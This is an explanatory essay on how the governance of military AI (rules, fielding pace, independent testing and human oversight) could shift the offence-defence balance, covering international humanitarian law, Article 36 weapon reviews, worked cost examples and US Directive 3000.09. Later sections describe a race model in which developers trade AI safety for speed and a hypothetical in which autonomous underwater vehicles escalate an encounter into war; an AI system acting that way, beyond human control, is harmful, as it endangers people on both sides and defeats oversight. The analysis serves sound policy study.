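# How the governance of military AI affects the balance between attack and defence

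## Military AI, strategic stability and the institutions that make the rules

Military artificial intelligence is armed forces' use of software that learns from data or reproduces some part of human judgement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses the term in its *Frequently asked questions* to cover autonomous weapons, decision-support systems, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Its governance consists of the laws, policies, checks and powers that determine which systems a state may build, how soon troops receive them, who examines them and who can stop them.

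Much of the debate about governing military AI concerns harm to civilians, but governance may also affect war and peace between states. A law that delayed defensive systems more than offensive ones would make attack easier. A warning system that nobody outside its programme had tested could lead a government to believe wrongly that missiles were on their way. Black (2026) argues in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* that AI could alter the balance between offence and defence, and counts the quality of governance and regulation among the factors that make a state militarily competitive. Whether governance affects this balance, and in which direction, depends on the kind of system and on what one means by "balance" and "stability", terms that specialists use rather loosely.

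### Three uses of AI

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A clear example is the close-in gun on a warship, which fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can stop it. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), navies and armies have used such defensive systems for years. The gun fires when its sensors detect something that matches a stored "target profile", such as a certain speed or radar signature, so the person who switches it on does not know exactly what it will hit, or when. The definition does not require AI, so it includes landmines. It excludes a drone that steers itself towards a target chosen by a person.

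A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action for a human to approve. Israel's Gospel, for example, proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and analysts vet the proposals (Buchan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*). Specialists say that a human is "in the loop" when a person must start each action, as Gospel's analysts are, and "on the loop" when a person watches and can intervene. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can shrink any safety advantage of being in the loop, because an analyst who approves every proposal adds little to the software.

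*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) includes nuclear command, control and communications among the areas where states might use AI. Early-warning software, for example, could compare satellite and radar signals and alert a duty officer that a missile launch is probably under way. Although this software would not select targets or fire weapons, its errors could do more damage than those of any gun, because they would reach a leader who believes there are only minutes to act.

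### Attack, defence and stability

The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Analysts often express it as the ratio of what each side must spend to prevail. If an attacker must spend three dollars to overcome each dollar of defence, the defence has the advantage; if thirty cents is enough, the offence has it. Whether a side gains an advantage by moving first, with the forces both sides already have, is a separate question. Bombers parked in the open may be easy to shoot down once in the air, but their owner still has a reason to launch them before the enemy destroys them on the ground.

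Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for arms in peacetime. The term comes from nuclear strategy. In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) complains that governments rarely define it and that some people use it to mean little more than peaceful relations. He prefers a narrower definition, in which a crisis is stable if neither side has, or believes it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" in 1960. Arms-race stability exists when the same fear gives neither side a reason to build up its forces.

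Acton treats crisis stability and arms-race stability as one phenomenon on different timescales. A frightened state can fire within minutes. It can raise its alert level within hours or days, as China's defence minister Lin Biao did in October 1969 because he expected a Soviet nuclear attack. It can move existing weapons within months, and Acton thinks that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned of an American study of a first strike. New submarines or mobile missiles take years. None of these steps requires an aggressive motive, and CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, warns that seemingly routine military preparations can work against the diplomacy meant to prevent a war.

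Acton's definition concerns nuclear weapons, though he includes conventional weapons that could destroy them. The same reasoning applies to ordinary armies. In 1914 the general staffs of Europe believed that whoever mobilised first would win quickly. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, but by then the belief had already encouraged them to mobilise early.

A defensive advantage usually calms rivals because each can protect itself for less than the other spends on attack. Suppose one state buys tanks and its neighbour can restore its own safety by spending less on anti-tank missiles. Because the missiles don't threaten anyone's territory, the next round of purchases is smaller and the arms race slows. A government that expects to hold its ground also loses little by waiting in a crisis.

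The best-known exception is missile defence. Two nuclear powers deter each other because each could absorb a first strike and still retaliate. A defence far too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles a rival has left after a first strike. The rival may therefore see it as part of a plan to attack, and may build more missiles or plan to fire earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this logic in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Its preamble, quoted in the journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, describes limits on missile defences as a way to curb the race in offensive arms and lower the risk of nuclear war. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* (Montgomery, 2006) raises a different objection. Where defence is better value than offence, every state invests in it, whatever its intentions, so a peaceful state must make large concessions to prove that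 it is peaceful.

Lonergan points out that the speed of AI can make a threat of retaliation more credible, since a rival has less chance of thwarting it. But that speed also undermines reassurance if nobody can halt the punishment once the rival has backed down.

### Rules, pace, auditing and oversight

Four features of governance could change these incentives. The differences between them are easier to see with a hypothetical weapon that uses a gun, a radar and a camera, linked by software, to protect an airfield from small attack drones.

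Before the work starts, the defence ministry decides that the gun may fire by itself only at uncrewed aircraft within two kilometres of the runway, and only while a soldier watches the screen. These are rules, meaning binding or declared limits on which military AI a state may build and how its forces may use it.

Pace is how quickly a system moves from development to use, and how quickly its makers change it afterwards. Here, the company delivers the first gun fourteen months after it signs the contract, then sends new software every three weeks because the enemy keeps changing its drones.

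Auditing means that people outside a programme check what a system does, using tests, records and investigations. Before an anti-drone gun is deployed at an airfield, for example, testers who do not answer to the programme's manager fly drones and a light aircraft past it in rain and under radio jamming. This kind of independent trial under realistic conditions is called operational testing. If the gun later fires at a rescue helicopter, outside investigators compare its log with the camera's recording.

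Oversight is the power of a person or body to question, stop or correct a use of AI. A soldier monitoring an AI-controlled gun has oversight if she can stop it in time. Her commander can switch the gun off for the night, the minister can withdraw it from service, and parliament can refuse to fund more of them.

It is easy to count the same thing twice. A requirement to test the gun is a rule, the test itself is auditing, and the authority to keep a failed gun out of service is oversight. Oversight can be close to worthless even when nobody breaks a rule. If the rules require a soldier to approve every shot but the drones arrive four seconds after the radar finds them, the soldier has almost no time to decide. The features also affect one another. If a trial takes two months and the software changes every three weeks, testers end up reporting on a version that the airfield no longer runs.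 In that case a faster pace has weakened auditing, though the rules have not changed.

### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to military AI as it does to any other means of war. Three of its principles govern the conduct of attacks.

Distinction means that a force may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when its planners should expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Because the test compares expectations at the time, a bad outcome alone does not prove that an attack was disproportionate. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, to give warning where circumstances permit, and to call off an attack that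 turns out to be unlawful.

The law of armed conflict defines an "attack" as an act of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Firing a gun to defend an airfield is therefore an attack, and the military using it must consider the harm its shells could do to civilians in a village where they land.

Autonomous weapons are hard to fit into this scheme because the user does not choose the individual target. The ICRC concludes that commanders must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active. They can do so only within tight limits. Missiles, radars and warships are military by nature, but a house becomes a military objective only through its use, and a soldier who surrenders is immediately protected. The ICRC therefore finds it difficult if not impossible to reconcile autonomous attacks on people with the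 principle of distinction. It adds that if a weapon acts too quickly for anyone to intervene, the law may require a slower one, provided that it is feasible and would spare civilians. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about how much the existing rules require.

On that reading, the law would restrict attack more than defence. A fixed gun inside a fence, supervised by a soldier on a screen, meets the conditions far more easily than a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target. Buchan also expects that if lawyers cannot get a satisfactory explanation of how an AI system works, they may limit it to defensive purposes, predictable surroundings or direct human control. But this conclusion is an inference from legal texts, and it holds only to the extent that states apply them.

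The main check on whether a new weapon complies with international law comes before it reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, obliges its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins when a state studies a weapon and continues through development and purchase. A reviewer can reject the weapon or approve it on conditions. The ICRC's 2006 guide says these conditions should go into the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. The reviewer considers normal and expected use and need not foresee every misuse.

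Few states are known to conduct these reviews. Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20, compared with more than 170 parties to the Protocol. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol but still review weapons, which the United States does as a matter of policy. A 2017 compendium by SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the procedures of nine countries, all of them Western. The true number of states that review weapons may be higher, since reviews tend to be secret, but rivals get no reassurance from reviews they cannot see.

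Article 36 also does not specify who must conduct the review. A standing committee, a single official, or even a commander with a legal adviser can do it. The review counts as auditing only if the reviewer is from outside the programme. AI makes the review harder whoever conducts it. Buchan observes that a system may pass its tests without anyone being able to explain why, and that its compliance may then be "more luck than judgement".

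Views also differ on what needs review. Buchan argues that Gospel and similar software are "means of warfare" because they shape the choice of targets, and that Article 36 therefore covers them. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, a narrower category that may exclude such software. Buchan would also require a new review after a material change, such as when software that guards a state's own networks gains the ability to pursue an intruder into enemy networks, but not when a drone becomes lighter. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. When new software arrives every three weeks, how often it is reviewed depends largely on who decides which changes are material.

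### Who can govern, and by what power

The law leaves most of the work to institutions within states, and their powers differ a good deal.

| Institution | What it can do | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders and defence ministries | Set policy and rules of engagement; approve, restrict or withdraw a system | They can relax their own policies |
| Test offices | Run or supervise trials and report the results | They need time, staff and access, and often cannot halt a programme |
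| Inspectors general | Investigate conduct inside a department | They recommend and seldom command |
| Legislatures | Pass statutes, grant or refuse money, demand reports | Secrecy, and a budget cycle slower than software |
| Courts | Decide whether a government or company has acted lawfully; block or order action | They need a case, and many defer to the executive on military questions |
| Suppliers | Attach conditions to contracts; control updates and technical access | The customer may find another supplier |
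| Alliances | Agree on common standards and share information | Members keep command of their own forces |
| Treaty bodies | Negotiate rules for the states that join | States can stay out, or block agreement |

The most detailed rules for a military AI system can come from a defence ministry's own policy, such as Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Treaties can bind more countries but take longer to agree. Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus, so individual countries can block proposals that many others support, as the news outlet Anews explains.

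Suppliers play a larger role in military AI than they did in most earlier weapons. Lonergan notes that innovation in AI comes largely from private companies, whose interests may differ from those of the governments they serve. The companies also own the models and training data, so outside testers may depend on the seller for access to the system they are testing.

States can also act without a treaty by taking confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as setting up a hotline or giving advance notice of an exercise, that lower the risk of misreading a rival. France has proposed such a measure for Article 36. States would agree on good practice and exchange information on how they review weapons.

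## How rules, pace, auditing and oversight could shift the balance

The founders of offence-defence theory studied tanks, fortresses and missiles. They wrote little about who sets the rules for a weapon or who tests it, but they did explain what makes states feel safe or threatened. Governance affects the balance if it changes what a rival can see, how much each side must spend, how fast each side adapts, or how often frightened officers act on false alarms.

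### Telling defence from attack

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the theory in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less secure, so that they arm too. Jervis thought its severity depended on whether attack or defence had the advantage, and on whether the forces that protect a state look different from those that threaten others. A fortress is clearly defensive, for example, but a tank can be used to hold a village or to seize one. Combining the two conditions gives four cases.

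| | Defensive forces look like offensive ones | Defensive forces look different |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | The most dangerous case, because even peaceful states must arm as if they meant to attack | Aggression may pay, but offensive purchases give neighbours warning |
| **Defence has the advantage** | The dilemma exists, but states can usually protect themselves without alarming others much | The safest case |

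AI makes it harder to tell defensive forces from offensive ones. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) note that the same pattern-recognition methods can detect an intrusion into a computer network or help an intruder evade detection. They conclude that whether AI favours attack depends on how people develop, deploy and control it. The six factors in their taxonomy include safeguards, such as auditing, and the social setting, which covers the strength of regulation. However, they study harm to society, not war between two states, and they class autonomous weapons as offensive because they put society at risk. Their scheme would count a warship's close-in gun as offensive, although it is among the most defensive weapons in a war between two navies. The taxonomy is useful for identifying causes but can't settle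 whether the attacker or the defender gains in a war.

Rules could restore some of the difference between attack and defence. If a state forbids its anti-drone guns to fire by themselves beyond two kilometres from a runway, a neighbour who believes the rule has no reason to fear the guns. But such a rule is hard to trust. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities until 2024, notes that outsiders cannot directly observe how much autonomy a system has (Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). A neighbour can see that a short-barrelled gun set in concrete is limited, but the state could remove a software limit overnight.

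Scholars of international relations disagree about whether restraint can ever reveal a state's intentions. According to *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021), defensive realists think a state's military posture may show what it wants, while offensive realists think it cannot, because aggressors have reasons to conceal their aims. On the second view, a published rule is weak evidence of intent because an aggressor could publish the same one. Rules would therefore seem to reassure mainly when breaking them would be slow or visible, and that condition is hard to meet with software.

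A rule may also bind only the state that adopts it. War on the Rocks, an online journal of security policy, reports strategy scholar Kenneth Payne's argument that the most responsible course may be to regulate no further than existing law requires. He worries that stricter standards would constrain one side while AI gave its adversaries a decisive advantage.

Payne's argument applies to some rules much more than to others. If a state requires an officer to approve every interception, its defences slow down and a rival without the requirement gains. Requiring approval for every strike across the border does not slow its defences. This rule could help even when only one side adopts it, because the rival has less reason to fear a surprise attack and therefore less reason to strike early. However, it may also slow retaliation, so the state must be confident that its forces would survive a first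 strike.

### Testing, delay and the price of an interception

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the cost ratio more exactly, as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

Their definition concerns whole campaigns, but similar arithmetic works for a single kind of engagement. All the figures that follow are invented. An attacking drone costs $30,000 and an interceptor costs $15,000. The defender keeps firing until the drone is down, and the ratio is the defender's spending divided by the attacker's. This turns Glaser and Kaufmann's fraction upside down, so here a figure above 1 favours the attacker:

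ratio = interceptor price ÷ (hit rate × drone price)

With a hit rate of 0.5, the defender needs two interceptors on average, so it spends $30,000 to destroy a $30,000 drone, a cost ratio of 1.0. If independent testers discover that the interceptor's camera loses drones against bright cloud, and engineers fix the fault, the hit rate could rise to 0.75 and the cost per kill would fall to $20,000. But trials take time, and if the attacker alters its drones while a trial is running, the hit rate of interceptors already in service may drop to 0.4, which would raise the cost per kill to $37,500.

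| Situation (invented figures) | Hit rate | Cost per drone destroyed | Ratio | Drones in 100 that survive two shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested interceptor | 0.5 | $30,000 | 1.0 | 25 |
| After testing and repair | 0.75 | $20,000 | 0.67 | about 6 |
| During a delay, after the attacker adapts | 0.4 | $37,500 | 1.25 | 36 |

Whether testing saves money depends on how long it takes. Suppose the enemy sends 100 drones a month for a year. If the defender skips the trial and relies on quick fixes that hold the hit rate at 0.5, it spends $36 million. If it runs the trial, the hit rate is 0.4 until the tested version arrives and 0.75 afterwards. It then spends $24 million over the year, plus $1.75 million for each month of the trial. Testing therefore saves money if it takes less than about seven months. The limit is shorter if the attacker can adapt to the tested version as well.

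A state that tests its attack drones as thoroughly as its defences slows both, but the effects probably don't cancel out, because defence gains more from reliability and loses more from delay. An attacker who launches a hundred cheap drones can accept thirty duds, while a defender who misses one drone may lose a fuel depot. Researchers on cyber conflict make much the same point. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, including that defence requires reliability and that it has more bureaucracy. The owner of a power grid has to check that a software repair will not cause a blackout, whereas an intruder whose tool fails can usually try another.

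Publishing test results also involves a trade-off. A report showing that an interceptor cannot reach beyond the border may calm a neighbour, but if it also reveals that the interceptor performs poorly in bright cloud, the neighbour's pilots will wait for those conditions. Horowitz also says that disclosure could help adversaries make their own AI more reliable and therefore more effective. The harm depends on the system. A state should want its rival's missile-warning software to work well, since a false alarm could kill people on both sides, but it has no such interest in the rival's attack drones. Horowitz thinks the easiest things to share would be methods that improve safety without improving capability, such as a modern equivalent of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, though he says it remains unclear how that could work technically.

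### When both sides invest more

The example held the number of weapons constant, but AI's largest effect may be to make drones and cyberattacks cheap enough to use in much larger numbers. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied how the balance changes as both sides invest more in a conflict. In their models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered software flaws, increasing investment helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

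In an invasion, a small defending army cannot cover all of a long front, so an attacker who concentrates its troops can find a gap. As both armies grow, the defender eventually closes the gaps, and extra attackers add less because only so many can fight on one stretch of ground.

A simplified version of this reasoning, with invented numbers, gives the same pattern for cyberattacks. In this example, a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and defender search independently, each finding any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))¹⁰. The attacker's chance of success is 61% when *p* is 10% and 94% when *p* is 50%. It falls back to 61% when *p* is 90%, and to about 9% when *p* is 99%, because the defender then misses very few flaws.

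Auditing helps the defender search for flaws. If the attacker finds half of a system's ten flaws and outside auditors help the defender find nine tenths of them, the attacker's chance of success falls from 94% to 40%, provided the defender also installs the repairs. If approval is so slow that only half the flaws are fixed when the attack comes, the chance is still 94% and the audit has made no difference. Faster approval would help the defence here, though a badly checked repair could add another flaw.

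Defenders may have little time to repair flaws. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) observes that the cost of training a model to a given standard keeps falling. An image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first, and others reach it later as the cost falls. In between, the leaders can use their stronger models to find and repair flaws before others exploit them with weaker models, but they lose this advantage if review takes longer than the interval. The paper warns that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that even a lead in AI would not be enough.

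A shift towards defence may not always be an improvement, according to the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. In the model, two states choose how heavily to arm and then decide whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a modest army is enough to deter. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and does relatively little damage. States do worst in between, where they need large forces to deter each other and the wars that still occur are large. If the model is right, a reform that turns a very strong offensive advantage into a moderate one could leave both sides worse off. But this result concerns states' total losses from arming and war, and a government that cares chiefly about avoiding war might still prefer the moderate advantage.

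### Racing and skimped safety

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford University, explains why competitors might neglect safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed, gaining one unit of progress for each unit of safety it gives up. The most advanced team wins, and its chosen level of safety, between 0 and 1, is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster for everyone. The teams also have a degree of "enmity", which is how much each minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

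When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's level of safety depends on its lead in capability, *d*, and the enmity between the teams, *e*. If the leader's safety is *s*, the team behind can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, which gives it a chance of about *s* − *d* of a good outcome. Letting the leader win has an expected value of *s*(1 − *e*) for the team behind. It therefore overtakes whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader has to keep its safety at or below *d*/*e* to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety to 0.6.

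In the full model, more teams and more enmity can both raise the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. More surprisingly, teams also run greater risks when they know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. This may be because, when everybody can see that the race is close, *d* in the formula is near zero and the leader can take few precautions without losing its lead. Openness about capabilities could therefore speed up the race, though openness about safety measures might slow it down.

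How far this applies to armies depends on who is harmed when a system fails. In the model, a disaster harms everyone equally, but an interceptor that doesn't work mostly harms the army that bought it, so that army has good reason to test it. Horowitz uses this point against the more pessimistic predictions, arguing that militaries want their systems to work and that systems with serious safety flaws by definition do not work well. His argument is persuasive for air-defence guns, but less so where the failure harms someone else, as when a targeting system misidentifies civilians, or both sides, as when a warning system triggers a war.

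Horowitz also doubts that faster technical progress always means more danger. Very slow progress makes armed forces hold back, and very fast progress may remove the faults before they matter. He thinks the risk is greatest when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to field a system that still has serious unsolved problems. On this view, the pace of fielding has to be judged against the pace of repair. Early fielding is dangerous if a system's makers need a year to correct a fault, and much less so if they need a week and somebody checks the correction.

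### Speed and the human check

Fast weapons can also change what leaders do in a crisis. Horowitz describes how a government might fear that a conventional war would be over before it could make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning, firing when sensors report incoming missiles rather than waiting for them to land, or give local commanders advance authority to fire. Both measures reduce oversight so that the government can respond faster.

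The opposite is also possible. If software recognises a launch two minutes sooner than a human crew would, the leader has two more minutes to think. Horowitz acknowledges that such arguments can support either conclusion and that nobody yet has the evidence to decide between them. Governance partly determines how the two minutes are used. A procedure could reserve them for a second check by a separate crew, or a commander could use them to fire earlier.

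A second invented example illustrates how careful checks reduce errors. An air-defence network produces 200 alerts in a month, and 1% of them, or two, are false. Officers with time to compare radar and camera images catch 90% of false alerts, so they miss an average of 0.2 a month. Officers who must decide in seconds catch 50%, so they miss an average of one. The shorter decision time raises the chance of at least one mistaken shot during the month from 19% to 75%.

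Careful checks also take longer, which can let attackers through. If the extra time lets through 5% of the 198 real attackers, about ten drones reach their targets in exchange for 0.8 fewer errors. The rushed procedure is better if an error means a wasted interceptor, but if it means shooting down an airliner or a rival's patrol aircraft, ten damaged warehouses may be the lesser harm. In nuclear early warning during peacetime, practically every alert is false. Out of 200 false alerts, careful checks would fail to recognise 20 as false and rushed checks 100, so no sensible state would rely on one layer of checking or on one officer.

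The example assumes that the officers really check. *Computer says, "war"?* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) argues that leaders who formally decide on nuclear use may end up merely endorsing the output of software they cannot understand or audit. It adds that rival agencies are likely to build their own systems, so a president could receive conflicting machine-generated assessments during a crisis. This might be a nuisance, or it might be a benefit, because the president would at least know that one of the systems was wrong.

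Erskine and Miller also discuss automated self-defence, where a machine responds to an apparent attack without a human decision. They cite a hypothetical scenario by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which autonomous underwater vehicles escalate an encounter into war, partly because one of them cannot recognise a warning shot as a signal. A human crew that receives a warning shot may decide to withdraw, even when its orders permit it to fire back, and an error rate does not account for this possibility.

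Oversight may itself depend on the military balance. Horowitz expects nuclear states to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike for them to retaliate. He thinks states that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea and possibly Pakistan, would be more tempted to automate. If he is right, a correlation between weak oversight and unstable crises would not prove that weak oversight caused the instability, because fear might have caused both.

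### Can anyone measure the balance?

All of this assumes there is a balance to shift. Critics have long objected that the balance has no agreed definition and that nobody can measure it. Lohn shows that people use the term to mean the likelihood of war, the relative expense of attack and defence, the damage that attacks do, the power to coerce, or how inconvenient it is to stay secure. He notes that estimates of the cost of offensive cyber operations vary by a factor of a million. Even the old rule of thumb that an invader needs three times the defender's forces has many exceptions.

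The invented interceptor illustrates the difficulty. After testing, it cost $20,000 per kill and let about six drones in a hundred survive two shots. A much cruder interceptor that costs $5,000 and hits a quarter of the time also costs $20,000 per kill. The ratio is 0.67 in both cases, yet 56 drones in a hundred would survive two shots from the crude version. An analyst who looked only at money would call the two defences equal, even though the crude one would leave the people it protects exposed to far more drones.

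Glaser and Kaufmann answered the critics by fixing a definition of the balance and arguing that analysts can estimate it. Military planners already forecast how a campaign between two particular armies would go, using the forces, terrain and weapons involved, and they can use the same methods to work out roughly what an attacker would need to win. The estimate applies to one pair of states at one time, and it assumes that both use their forces as well as they can. Lohn, more modestly, considers a single definition "probably not feasible or even desirable" and thinks it more useful to ask which way a new technology shifts the balance. Knowing the direction is often enough for governance. Analysts can see that slow repairs have lowered a hit rate without knowing whether attack or defence is ahead overall. But they still have to specify which measure is changing, because cost and leakage can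 move in different directions, as the two interceptors show.

A deeper objection comes from Stephen Biddle, an American scholar of military strategy, who argued in *Military Power* (2004) that how armies use their forces matters more than the weapons they have. If skill can reverse the result with similar equipment, a balance calculated from technology will predict little. In the spring of 1918 German troops broke through trench lines of a kind that had stopped nearly every attack for three years. They had no dramatic advantage in weapons and relied largely on short, accurate bombardments and on small groups that moved from cover to cover. In July 1944 Operation Goodwood, a large British armoured attack near Caen, failed to break through a deep and well-prepared German defence despite great superiority in tanks and aircraft.

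Glaser and Kaufmann can answer that they set skill aside deliberately, by assuming that both sides fight as well as possible. This keeps the concept simple, but real armies often fight badly. Biddle's argument seems to deserve more weight in predicting who will win. It does less to weaken the claim that governance matters, because training, testing and the authority to stop a system are part of how an army uses its weapons. But it does undermine any attempt to predict the outcome of a war from the quality of an AI model alone. Horowitz agrees with Biddle on this point, describing leadership in technology as "less than half the battle".

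### Good governance as a military advantage

If organisation matters that much, careful governance might make an army stronger. Osonde Osoba argues along these lines in *AI Governance for Military Decision Making* (2025). He observes that competition pushes armed forces to adopt AI, which makes their organisations more complex, and that there are few precedents for governing the result. He proposes a minimal set of governance standards adapted from private companies, which he argues can create an "organizational culture of accountability" that combines technical knowledge with practised judgement. He also points out benefits that AI could bring to military decisions, and offers hypotheses about the strategic consequences for institutions that adopt governance programmes.

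One way such a benefit could arise is through trust. Horowitz thinks that people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally as much as its performance justifies. Too little trust is also harmful. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature, and research suggests that their army performed worse as a result. Independent tests could shorten the periods of excessive trust and distrust, because a commander who has seen where a system fails knows when to rely on it.

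*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) would build this idea into how the Pentagon judges whether a system is ready for use. Besides technical performance, assessors would look at whether a programme documents its training data, tracks versions of its model, and has plans to monitor the system in service. One possible indicator is certification by an independent test organisation. The proposal calls governance measures "deliberate frictions", so its supporters accept some delay in exchange for a system that troops can depend on.

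This argument is plausible, but so far it rests on reasoning and analogy. A convincing test would compare similar units with and without such standards, and armies have little reason to publish the results. Even if the standards help an army, they do not necessarily favour defence, because an army whose AI is well tested, well understood and promptly repaired will both defend and attack better. A neighbour that cannot tell which the army is preparing for may see its good governance as another reason to arm.

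## The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 makes some defensive weapons easier to approve than most other autonomous weapons. Its text therefore shows how well the distinction between attack and defence works when officials have to write it into a rule.

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). A 2017 change corrected only titles and references. The latest publicly known version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023), the revision added ethical principles and a full-page flowchart and lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24, but it still did not forbid autonomous weapons. The Congressional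 Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, corrects the frequent claim in news reports that US policy prohibits them. The directive is internal policy, not a statute, so the department's leaders can rewrite it and a president can order them to.

### Who picks the target

The glossary classes a weapon as autonomous if it can pick and attack its own targets once switched on, even when an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that an officer sends against one column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches for any tank of that model is autonomous, even if both carry the same camera and recognition software.

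Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. Whether they count as semi-autonomous depends partly on how crews use them. They qualify if crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets the crews chose.

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, mines or systems that are not weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, told reporters other policies already governed cyber systems. The exclusion of systems that are not weapons has become more important since then. If the department does not class a decision-support system as a weapon system, the directive does not cover it, even if it proposes targets.

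### What "appropriate" human judgement means

The directive requires every weapon it covers to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Commanders can exercise judgement without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed writing the directive's phrase about human judgement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

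This flexibility makes sense because a rule requiring human approval for every shot would make a warship's close-in gun useless against a missile that arrives within seconds. But it also means that two conscientious officials could disagree about whether the same loitering munition meets the standard, with nothing in the text to settle the matter.

Other clauses are easier to test. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. Its controls must show which actions the operator performs and which the machine does, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

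### The two reviews and the testing duties

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, and any one of them can stop it by refusing. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US officer, take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

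The first review mostly concerns designs and plans. Officials verify, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that the programme has a test plan, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. By the second review, officials need evidence that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures, and that someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use that could make it fail. Testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. This requirement fits Horowitz's argument about pace, because officials must consider the speed of repairs before troops receive the weapon.

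A modified weapon has to go through both reviews again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the earlier approval. When a weapon's software changes every few weeks, how often it needs new reviews depends largely on how broadly officials worded that approval.

A working group supports the reviewers. It includes representatives of the department's lawyers, operational test office, chief digital and AI officer, and several parts of the Joint Staff. All its members must be federal employees or serving military personnel. They can check a programme from outside it, as auditors do, but the whole procedure stays inside the government.

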